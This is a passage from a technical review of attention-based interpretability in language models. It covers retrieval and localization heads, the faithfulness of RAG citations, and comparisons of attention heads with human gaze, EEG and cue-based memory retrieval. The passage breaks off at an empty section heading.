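Sun and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the words. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank and records how far the answer's logit falls. Integrated gradients starts from an entirely blank input, moves to the real one in ten steps, and adds up how strongly the answer's logit responds to each token along the way. Plain attention takes the most influential head in the last layer and shows its attention weights. The fourth method, MechLight, is their own and has two steps:

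1. At the point where the model produces its answer, compute how much each head in every layer adds to the logit of "Ankara" and to the logit of "Newport". Pick the head that most favours the answer the model gave over the other one.
2. Use that head's attention weights as the highlights.

A head's contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the head's output with the vector the model uses to compute that logit. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Ankara" and 0.5 to that of "Newport", its score is the difference, 1.5. A head that adds 3 to both logits has a score of 0, because it doesn't favor either token.

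The table gives the main results. The first two columns show how much the five highest scores reduce uncertainty about where the answer came from, with 100% meaning that no uncertainty remains. The last two columns are based on the answer word's rank among all the words in the passage. A word ranked first scores 1, one ranked second 0.5 and one ranked tenth 0.1.

| Method | Passage or memory? (conflicting) | Which of two passages? | Answer word, one conflicting passage | Answer word, two passages |
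|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | varies widely |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | less | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Plain attention | about 9% | less | 0.147 | 0.162 |

(The figures for one passage are medians, except the one for plain attention, which is a mean.)

MechLight did best overall. Feature ablation was slightly better at distinguishing use of the passage from use of memory when the two conflicted, but its results varied a lot between models and datasets, and it fell behind when the passage was irrelevant. MechLight and plain attention both show the attention weights of a single head, so their results differ because they choose different heads. This fits the earlier finding that attention weights can be informative but are not explanations by default.

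I would discount MechLight's lead a little, because it needs both candidate answers in advance and picks a head that favours whichever one the model gave. The other methods use only the answer the model gave. A user with an ordinary question rarely has a rival answer to supply.

Even the best scores are low, removing only a quarter of the uncertainty, and every method got worse as passages grew longer. In the dataset where this decline was most severe, all of them did poorly at ranking the answer word among the top ten. With two long passages, MechLight and plain attention tended to favour the earlier one, whichever passage the answer came from, while feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one. Reversing the passages didn't remove these biases. The models may be sensitive to position, but they can't favour both passages at once, so at least some of the bias probably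 comes from the methods.

Sun and colleagues also read 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied the answer from the passage but none of the five top-ranked words was the answer. Some of the top-ranked words were words like "The" or punctuation, and others were part of the question. In about half the failures from one of the long datasets, they were names and descriptions next to the answer. I am not sure that all of these are errors. The design shows which passage the answer came from, but the model also had to connect "Ankara" with the club and its headquarters, and a person explaining the answer might well mark those words too.

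### Finding and removing retrieval heads

MechLight picks a new head for each answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that do the same job in many different texts. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to find one sentence (the needle) in a long text about something else. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They checked that the models could not answer from memory.

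As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same one the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which it gets credit. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model and called a head a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Between 3 and 6% of heads qualified, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero. Further training for chat or for longer texts changed the scores little, with correlations above 0.8 between a base model and the versions trained from it.

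Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the test below 50%. Masking random heads did far less damage. With the strongest heads masked, a model might recall the sandwich but leave out the park, and with more masked, it made something up, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. When models made things up, the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the text, an attention sink.

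Masking retrieval heads also lowered F1 by as much as 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. It hurt step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps, but made little difference when the model answered immediately, presumably from memory.

This score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) pointed out. Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower" and the question is "Who lives in Paris?" A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower", where earlier layers have stored information about Yuki, and raise the logit of "Yuki". The score would not count this head's contribution, because the token it attends to is not the one the model outputs.

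Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore score heads by what they write to the output. Their method, LOCOS, computes the contribution of each token j through a head as

φ(j) = α(j) × (u · v(j))

where α and v are the attention weight and the projected value, as before, and u is the vector that the model uses to score the correct answer. In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. The older approach would favour the wrong head.

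LOCOS then adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts what an equally long stretch of the remaining text contributes on average. In a made-up example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 and the rest of the text contributes 58.3. The rest averages 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Without the subtraction, a head that promoted "Yuki" from every position in the text would look like a retrieval head.

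Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on questions whose wording doesn't match the needle. They ablated a head by replacing its query with an average one, so that it no longer searched for anything in particular. They measured ROUGE-L, which here is the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 heads under the older copying score left it at 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. Ablating LOCOS heads lowered the score to near zero in five of the six models tested, and to about 0.08 in the sixth.

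One objection is that the method picks heads that push towards the correct answer, so removing them is bound to hurt performance. To test this, Gema and colleagues ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that push towards the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. This only partly answers the objection, because a head can also get a negative score by pushing against the answer from within the needle, and I would not expect removing such heads to hurt. I find the tests on other tasks more convincing. Ablating the LOCOS heads left arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near normal, but on Qwen3-8B it cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs.

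To test how much it matters that LOCOS looks at what heads write, Gema and colleagues repeated the procedure with attention weights in place of φ. Ablating the 50 heads this version ranked highest reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, a worse result than LOCOS achieved but much better than the copying score's. The attention version and LOCOS were about equal on two other models, and on Gemma-3-27B the attention version found heads whose removal did more damage. Much of the copying score's weakness therefore came from requiring an exact copy. Attention to the right place is a better guide than the earlier disputes might suggest, although LOCOS is more consistent across models.

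The results apply to the heads as a group. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B were also in the LOCOS top ten. The results don't justify calling any single head the place where the model looks things up, let alone comparing it with a particular step in human memory. The experiments show that a small set of heads carries information from a known sentence to the answer. They did not test human readers, who might find the same sentence by a quite different procedure.

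### Localization heads in images

Models that take images as well as text also have heads that select evidence. The model receives an image as a grid of visual tokens, about 8,100 for a high-resolution photograph. Only a few of them matter for a question about the colour of a kite. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that combining the attention of three heads was enough to locate the object that a phrase refers to.

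To find out whether such heads affect answers, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) used images in which a box marks the relevant object in *Look at Where You Think*. They first checked that the box contained the evidence. Masking the box cut Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 59.2% when they masked an equal area elsewhere. They then removed visual tokens after the model had encoded the whole image. With only the tokens inside the box, the model got 60.7% of questions right, about the same as with the full image (60.1%). With an equal number of tokens from elsewhere, it got 38.0% right.

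Wang and colleagues ranked 128 heads by how much more they attended to the box than to areas of the same size. In one experiment, they selected eight heads using 96 questions and tested them on 95 others. The model chose its answers without any reasoning. Setting the outputs of those eight heads to zero lowered accuracy from 52.6% (50 correct answers) to 36.8% (35). Removing random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 52.6%.

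That test was small, but a larger one supports the same conclusion. It used 1,396 questions and let the model reason at length. Removing the top four heads lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while removing four random heads lowered it to 73.5%.

The timing of the attention matters. During reasoning, these heads clearly preferred the relevant object to an equal area of background when the model was stating a fact about it. When the model stated its final answer, they had no preference at all. A heatmap made at the answer would have suggested that the model ignored the evidence, when it had used it earlier. (Attention at the answer comes up again with letter counting.)

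Wang and colleagues also trained the heads to attend to the boxes while the model stated facts, much as others have trained attention on human rationales. Together with training on correct answers, this raised accuracy to 76.6%. The same final stage of training without the attention target reached 75.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The benefit was clearer in an earlier stage, where models that received attention training scored 1.8 points higher than models that did not.

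*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes that the models first identify an object and then work out its extent. Removing the heads most important for naming an object also made the models much worse at locating it, even though the two tasks relied on largely different heads. This could also happen if the two tasks shared an earlier step, so I would treat the sequence as a hypothesis.

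The boxes mark where the object is and do not record anyone's gaze. These results therefore do not show that models look where people look, since any person or model has to get the colour of a kite from the kite.

### Citations to sources the model did not use

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search for documents, give them to a language model along with the user's question, and have the model cite them in its answer. A reader can check whether a cited document supports the claim, but not whether the model used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model might write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization.

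Researchers ran one such test on Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer with citations. After the model had answered a question from five documents, they took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, added it to the end of a different document, and ran the model again. A citation to that document would suggest that the model was matching words, because a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence for anything when it is added to a text about something else.

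When the phrase was added to a document that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, the model then cited that document in 57% of cases. The figure was 55% for documents it had already cited for something else, and 12% for random documents. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation under the most favourable condition. It does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful, although it is often quoted as if it did, and Wallat and colleagues' own summary can easily be read that way.

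Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stricter count. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

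They counted a case only if the model cited the altered passage for the original claim. When they planted text in passages that the model had not cited before, this happened for 14.0% of claims on the dataset that Wallat and colleagues had used, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other datasets.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words. By design, this rate was 0% for previously uncited passages and 100% for passages already cited for another sentence. Counting any citation to an already cited passage gave rates of 79 to 90% after the planting, but because the rate was 100% before it, these high rates do not show that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage and had no such control, so I would not rely on it. The control does not explain the fall from 57% to 14.0%, which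 must have more to do with the different model, instructions and scoring.

Rewarding models for correct answers during training did not solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None cited much more faithfully, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

Planting is the weakest design in this section for establishing where an answer came from. It shows that adding a few words can change which document the model cites, but not whether the original answer came from the model's memory, the document it first cited, or both. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the added phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

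van Dort and Heuss (2026) did so in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, using activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The instructions were to cite the document only if the model used it. To measure the tendency to cite, they subtracted the logit of a full stop from that of the opening bracket of a citation.

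Patching the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that early layers mark the name as one that also occurs in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model gives a citation. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. One would expect it to be if citing depended mainly on the model having taken the answer from the document.

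The researchers could also control citing directly. Strengthening the components they had identified restored over 90% of missing citations with a 20% increase, and weakening others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones, with little effect on the answers. So whether the model cites can depend partly on matching names, separately from how it works out the answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model ignored the document in any given case, but it could have answered a question as familiar as the capital of Uganda from memory and produced the same citation.

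## Attention heads compared with human gaze and brain activity

Comparisons of attention in neural networks with people's eye movements and brain activity often find a resemblance, but researchers have rarely checked whether the model needs the components that resemble people. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* and found that the heads most similar to human brain activity mattered much less for the answer than heads chosen for their causal effect.

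### From fixations to a map

A reader's eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to another, taking in almost nothing during the jump. An eye tracker records where each fixation falls and how long it lasts. Researchers assign each fixation to a word, add up the time spent on each word and divide by the total. If someone spends 600 milliseconds on "Oslo", 300 on "bakery" and 100 on "there", the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These shares sum to 1, as attention weights do, so researchers can compare the two word by word.

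Assigning fixations to words takes some judgement. In Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), *OASST-ETC Dataset*, the recorded positions sometimes drifted up or down, so a fixation seemed to fall on a neighbouring line. If the nearest word was on another line and further to the right, the researchers moved the fixation back to the line the person had been reading. The readers never fixated on about half of the words. People can often recognise a short word without looking straight at it, so a fixation map misses some of what a reader takes in.

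Images have no words to assign fixations to, so researchers draw a blurred spot at each fixation, stronger for longer ones, and add up the spots to make a heatmap.

Most of these studies compare the human map with the model's using Spearman's correlation, which ranks the words or image regions in each map by how much attention they received and compares the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

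### Gaze and attention in reading

*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared attention in BERT and two other early transformers with gaze recordings from 12 native English speakers. The participants read some sentences freely, some to judge whether a film review was positive, and some to identify a relation between things mentioned in a Wikipedia sentence.

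The correlation between BERT's attention and human gaze depended heavily on how attention was measured. On 48 sentences that people had read both freely and to identify a relation, average attention in BERT's last layer had a correlation of only 0.12 with fixations during free reading. Brandl and colleagues then computed attention flow, which treats the weights in all layers as a network of pipes and calculates how much can flow from each input word to the top layer. This raised the correlation to 0.69, close to the 0.72 between people's fixations in the two kinds of reading.

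However, word rarity in English alone reached 0.58, because people look longer at rare words, and E-Z Reader, a hand-built model of eye movements, reached 0.57. Much of the match can therefore arise without a search for evidence. Attention flow also matched free reading better than reading for a relation (0.69 against 0.62), and training BERT on the relation task did not improve its match with people doing that task. Attention flow seems to reflect general reading habits more than the selection of evidence.

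Brandl and colleagues also gave a trained BERT classifier the words of a sentence a few at a time, starting with the most important, and recorded how quickly its confidence in the right label rose. Of the several measures of importance they tried, the most effective came from two small networks trained only on the task. Those networks' scores matched human gaze less well than attention flow did, so resemblance to gaze was a poor guide to which words a classifier needs.

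In the study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, 24 people read pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. The base version of Llama 3.1 generally matched their reading times better than either its instruction-tuned version or a reward model built on it, even though reward models are trained to predict such choices. Older models of the BERT type, which read text in both directions, matched them better still.

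Word length may account for part of these correlations. Readers spent more time on longer words (a correlation of 0.43), and a word's attention score was the sum of its tokens' scores. Longer words tend to have more tokens, so they could have both longer reading times and higher attention scores for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Where people look and how sharply they focus

A model's attention can rank image regions in a similar order to people's attention and still be distributed quite differently across them. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) measured both the ranking and the distribution in four captioning models.

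Each model had an encoder that turned the image into a grid of 196 patches and a decoder that attended to those patches while writing a caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN), which combines neighbouring parts of an image step by step, or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder was either an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network studied in the early disputes about attention, or a transformer. All four models learned from the same captions.

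The researchers compared the models with 49 people who viewed 200 photographs. In the social task, 27 people said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. In the description task, the other 22 described the scene. People differ in where they look, and the average correlation between two people's gaze maps was only 0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the description task. The table therefore gives each model's correlation as a percentage of this human average. For the transformer decoders, it shows the result for the head, out of 32, that best matched people's gaze. The researchers chose this head using one set of images and tested it on another.

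| | Match with gaze, social task | Match with gaze, description | Effective number of patches attended to | Similarity of maps between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89% | 89% | about 195 | 0.75 |
| ViT + LSTM | 81% | 83% | about 195 | 0.77 |
| CNN + transformer | 74% | 60% | 91–118 | 0.34 |
| ViT + transformer | 57% | 47% | 121–148 | 0.35 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 18–26 | 0.66 |

The LSTM decoders' attention correlated best with human gaze, even though it was spread almost evenly over the whole picture. This is possible because Spearman's correlation compares only how the regions rank. Suppose people spend 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 of their time looking at three regions, and a model gives those regions weights of 0.340, 0.335 and 0.325. The correlation is 1, although people looked mostly at one region and the model weighted all three almost equally.

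The transformer decoders focused more sharply than the LSTM decoders but agreed less about where to focus, and their focus was still far less sharp than people's. They also changed their attention maps between tasks more than people did, while the LSTM decoders changed theirs less. No model was the most human-like on every measure, so anyone claiming that a model "looks where people look" should specify the measure.

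Simple baselines also scored highly. People tend to look at the middle of a photograph, and a map of where they had looked in the other 199 images reached 94% in the description task, higher than any of the four models, even though it contained no information about the image being tested. In the social task, marking the outlines of people reached 98%. After the bias towards the centre was removed statistically, the best model's match fell from 89% to 68% in the social task and to 54% in the description task. Molmo 7B-D, a much larger model trained by others, still scored 78% and 89% respectively. So there is some agreement about particular images, but the raw scores overstate it.

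Christian and colleagues also used the attention maps to predict brain scans of eight other people looking at photographs. The choice of encoder clearly affected how well the maps predicted brain activity, but the choice of decoder had no overall effect. With a CNN encoder, the transformer decoder's maps predicted brain activity better than the LSTM's, although the LSTM's were better at predicting gaze. The maps predicted activity least well in the parietal cortex, a region that helps determine where people attend. That may not mean much, since the people in the scanner had to keep their eyes on the centre of the image and report whether they had seen it before.

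None of these scores measures whether the caption depended on the attention.

### Comparing a brain signal with an attention head

Brain signals are harder to compare with a model than gaze is. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp over time, whereas an attention head produces a vector. No part of the voltage trace corresponds to any particular number in that vector.

A common solution is to compare relations between responses. Researchers show both systems the same set of stimuli and measure how different each system's responses are for every pair. They arrange the results in a grid called a representational dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per stimulus, and then correlate the two grids. Here is an invented example with four stimuli, which make six pairs:

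| Pair | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain signal | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Attention head | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

From most to least similar, the brain signal orders the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 2–3, 1–3, 2–4, 1–4. The head's order is the same for the first three and differs after that, and Spearman's correlation is 0.83. Both systems respond similarly to stimuli 1 and 2, and to 3 and 4. They could do so for different reasons, for instance if the head responds to the number of distinct symbols and the brain signal to how hard the stimulus is. (Whether such a match justifies talk of a shared process is a question for later.)

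### Brain scores and causal effects

Pinier and colleagues applied this method to a puzzle in which people see seven icons and choose the eighth. In one pattern, AAABAAA, the answer is B. The models saw words instead of icons. For example, this pattern could appear as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". The puzzle used eight patterns, with new items each time, so neither people nor models could solve it by remembering particular icons or words.

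The human data came from an earlier experiment that recorded EEG and eye movements from 25 adults, for up to 400 trials each. The researchers took the signal from 17 electrodes at the front of the head during the 600 milliseconds after the start of each fixation on the sequence, and averaged it into one waveform per pattern. For each of the 28 pairs of the eight patterns, they calculated dissimilarity as 1 minus the correlation between the two waveforms.

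They tested 17 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. Each prompt contained three solved examples before the question, and an answer counted as correct only if the right word was the model's single most probable next token. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 87.5%. Every head in every model then received three scores:

- Brain score: the correlation between the head's dissimilarities and the human ones.
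- Patching score: the head's causal effect on the answer, from activation patching. The researchers inserted the head's average output from intact prompts into scrambled ones with no pattern, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. For most models they used a faster approximation of this procedure.
- Concept score: how consistently the head represents the pattern. A head scores high if its outputs are similar for items with the same pattern, whether the items use English words, German words or symbols, and whether or not the prompt lists possible answers.

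The heads with the highest patching scores are called function-vector heads. Their outputs combine into a function vector, a compact representation of a task that the model has picked up from examples, and this vector causally drives the model's performance. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors depend heavily on format. Vectors for the same concept were nearly unrelated when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Selecting heads for consistency across formats yielded a largely different set, whose more stable representations the paper calls concept vectors. Within a model, the heads that best represent a concept therefore need not be the ones that drive the answer.

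In the pattern task, the brain score was almost unrelated to the patching score. The correlation across heads averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. The brain score's correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 but varied a lot by model, from positive in all the Llama models and the Qwen models without instruction tuning to negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

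The 0.017 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most heads have tiny causal effects, which are hard to rank. In Llama-3.1-70B, effect sizes from the fast approximation and from full patching had a correlation of 0.98, but the two methods' rankings of all heads had a correlation of only 0.60. If two measurements of the same effect rank heads so differently, a ranking by brain score is unlikely to match either closely.

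The ablations avoid this problem. Pinier and colleagues set heads to zero in order of each score, starting with the highest, and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random heads. Averaged over the models, the largest extra loss of accuracy was:

- 42.6 percentage points for the patching score, with 12.5% of heads removed
- 20.7 points for the concept score, with 19.5% removed
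- 12.8 points for the brain score, with 24.5% removed

The patching score predictably did best because it selects heads for their effect on the answer. The comparison with random heads is more informative. In 15 of the 17 models, removing brain-aligned heads did more damage than removing random ones, which shows that brain-aligned heads do contribute. But selecting heads by their resemblance to this brain signal would miss most of the heads that matter.

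### Novelty and repetition heads

Pinier and colleagues also recorded how the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B with the highest brain scores divided their attention among the seven symbols of each pattern. Nine favoured the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, and seven favoured repeated symbols, such as the second A. The researchers called the first group novelty heads and the second repetition heads, and used each group's average attention profile as a template to find similar heads in all 17 models.

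On average, 46.7% of all heads in a model matched the novelty profile, compared with 44.4% of the 20 heads with the highest brain scores. The profile therefore cannot be what makes a head resemble the brain signal. Repetition heads were slightly more common among the brain-aligned heads than elsewhere (22.6% against 17.5%).

Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads did. Removing novelty heads never lowered it by more than 0.3 points beyond the effect of random removal, and over most of the range it lowered accuracy less. When 30% of heads were removed, accuracy was 14 points higher with novelty heads removed than with random heads removed. The same was true of Llama-3.1-70B on seven of eight other tests, which included finding a fact in a long text and working out what a pronoun refers to.

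Yet the novelty heads tended to attend more to the icons people looked at longer. For each model, the researchers took the 1% of heads closest to the novelty template and compared their attention with how long people looked at each icon. The correlation averaged 0.373 and was positive in all 17 models. For repetition heads, it averaged −0.285 and was negative in all 17.

Novelty heads and people shift their attention in similar ways when the pattern changes, but they do not have the same overall preferences. Before correlating the maps, the researchers subtracted each position's average over the eight patterns, which removes any general preference for a position, such as the first or last icon. Without this step, the correlation for novelty heads was slightly negative (−0.051).

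It is also unclear what novelty heads and human gaze have in common. Five of the eight patterns contain exactly one symbol that appears only once, and in all five that symbol is the answer. In ABABCDC, for example, D appears only once and comes next. The correlation between novelty heads and gaze averaged 0.47 on these five patterns and 0.12 on the other three. People may have looked at the single symbol because it stood out or because they had worked out that it was the answer. A pattern like AABBCAA would separate the two explanations, since C appears only once but the next symbol is B.

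Function-vector heads also attended to the odd symbol in those five patterns, where their correlation with gaze was 0.28, compared with 0.00 on the other three. Removing these heads severely reduced the model's performance, whereas removing novelty heads had little effect. Similarly, heads B and C in the example of Marta's bakery both attend to "Oslo", but only C affects the answer, so a gaze map cannot distinguish between them.

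### How far the result reaches

Another experiment by Pinier and colleagues makes the novelty heads harder to dismiss. In Llama-3.1-70B, they removed the 130 strongest repetition heads and, separately, 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers. Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing the novelty heads lowered it by 15 points, the opposite of the main result.

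The main experiment compared the novelty heads with an equal number of random heads but did not match them by layer. Heads matter much more in some layers than in others, so the novelty heads may have seemed unimportant partly because those most like the template are in less important layers. The main result is good evidence that the novelty profile does not identify the heads that matter, but it is weak evidence that novelty heads do nothing.

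Removing heads can also understate their role if other heads carry the same information. After the 130 repetition heads were removed, a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of later heads. The drop in accuracy therefore did not come from losing information about the pattern, and the experiment does not show what the repetition heads contribute.

The comparison represents human brain activity with only a single grid of 28 numbers, averaged across participants, with more weight given to those with more usable recordings. Because participants looked around the sequence at their own pace, the signal may reflect visual inspection and difficulty as well as reasoning. The comparison might single out different attention heads if it used other electrodes, time windows or brain scans.

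A noisy brain signal would also weaken the correlation between brain scores and any other measure. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in some Llama models the same brain scores correlated with the concept scores at more than 0.3. The safest conclusion is that resemblance to this brain signal was a poor way to find the heads on which the answer depends in this task.

### Evidence that brain-like components matter

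Two other studies seem to contradict this. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. (A unit here is one number in the vector that a layer passes on, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them.)

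Removing the top 1% of these units destroyed the models' ability to produce language. Mistral-7B normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after the researchers removed a random 1% of units. Without the language units, it repeated the word "fool". The language units also predicted recordings from the human language areas better than random units did, especially when the researchers used only a few units.

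AlKhamissi and colleagues selected these units for their response to language and only afterwards compared them with the brain. The units were both important and brain-like, but this doesn't show that selecting units for brain-likeness would find the important ones. Suppose a model has 100 important units, all of which resemble the brain, and 2,000 unimportant units that also resemble it. Fewer than 1 in 20 of the brain-like units would be important. The findings of AlKhamissi and colleagues and of Pinier and colleagues would then both be true of the same model.

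The interventions differ as well. As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, disabling the units a model needs to process sentences disrupts every task it receives in words. They used similar methods to look for units specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people's beliefs, and found such units in only some of the models. The pattern task is closer to reasoning than to ordinary language, so the clear result for language may not carry over.

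Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed whole models instead of removing parts. They trained small models to keep predicting text well while making the models' internal vectors as useless as possible for predicting brain scans of people reading stories. The control models went through the same training, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. This separates the loss of brain-related information from any damage done by the training itself.

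On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language, the models trained to predict the real brain scans less accurately did worse overall than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on one set of scans and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had removed less of the match with the brain. Models trained to predict the scans more accurately outperformed the controls in every setting, but not always the original models.

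The most likely explanation is that brain activity during reading reflects many properties of language, such as whether a word is a noun or what it refers to. Removing the information a model needs to predict the scans would then also remove information about some of these properties. The tests used classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors, and such classifiers can detect information that a model does not use. A model that loses its resemblance to the brain can also lose useful information, even if the heads that most resemble the brain contribute little to a particular task.

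To connect these findings directly, researchers could repeat Pinier and colleagues' procedure with ordinary reading. They would rank heads by how well each predicts brain scans of people reading stories, remove the highest-ranked ones, and test the model's understanding of the same stories. They should compare this with removing random heads from the same layers, because the results for novelty heads suggest that the choice of layer can reverse the outcome.

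## Attention as a model of memory retrieval during reading

Gaze recordings show where readers look, but readers also have to recall earlier words, often without looking at them again. The subject of a sentence may be ten words before its verb, and readers must connect the two to understand the verb. Psycholinguists have a detailed theory of how people do this, and it resembles attention in a transformer closely enough that several groups have used attention weights to predict reading times. Because the theory describes an operation that both people and transformers might carry out, these studies bear more directly on process correspondence than gaze maps do.

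### Retrieval by cues

Cue-based retrieval theory assumes that people can keep only one to three items in the focus of attention and have to retrieve anything else from working memory. Each new word supplies cues, which are features that the needed item should have. The reader compares the cues with all stored items at once and retrieves the best match. Retrieval gets harder when other items match some of the cues.

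Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, illustrate this with two sentences that Julie Van Dyke tested in 2002. Both begin with a worker who was surprised, and they continue:

- "the resident who was living near the dangerous warehouse was complaining"
- "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining"

At "was complaining", the reader needs a subject, preferably an animate one. "Resident" matches both cues in both sentences. "Warehouse" matches neither in the first sentence but matches one in the second, where it is the subject of "was dangerous". Van Dyke found that people read "was complaining" more slowly in the second sentence. Distance cannot explain this, since seven words separate "resident" from its verb in both. But the second sentence also contains an extra clause, so this pair alone doesn't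 prove that the similar noun caused the delay.

Interference can also speed reading up. "The key to the cabinets are rusty" is as ungrammatical as "The key to the cabinet are rusty", but people read the faulty verb faster after "cabinets". Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction. According to the usual explanation, "are" supplies the cues "subject" and "plural". "Key" matches only the subject cue and "cabinets" only the plural cue, so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" and miss the error that would otherwise slow them down.

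### Where attention resembles retrieval, and where it doesn't

*Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (Ryu and Lewis, 2021) connected this theory to attention in GPT-2, and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023) set out the parallel in detail. An attention head's query corresponds to the cues, because the head compares it with every stored item. The keys correspond to the features of those items, and the attention weights correspond to their activation, the theory's term for how available an item is. Researchers had to choose the features by hand in earlier computer models of the theory, whereas a transformer learns its own by predicting the next word.

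The most obvious difference is the number of retrievals. If each head in GPT-2 small performs a retrieval, the model makes 144 at every token, whereas the theory allows one or two per word.

Attention also differs from the theory in what it retrieves. If "resident" gets a weight of 0.6 and "warehouse" 0.4, a head returns the same 60:40 blend every time, whereas under the theory a reader would retrieve the resident on some occasions and the warehouse on others. Some versions of the theory also allow retrieval to fail when no item is active enough, which cannot happen in a head because its weights always sum to 1.

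Finally, the theory usually assumes that memory stores whole phrases, while an ordinary transformer stores a set of keys and values for each token. The studies below try to remove some of these differences.

### A model with a single head

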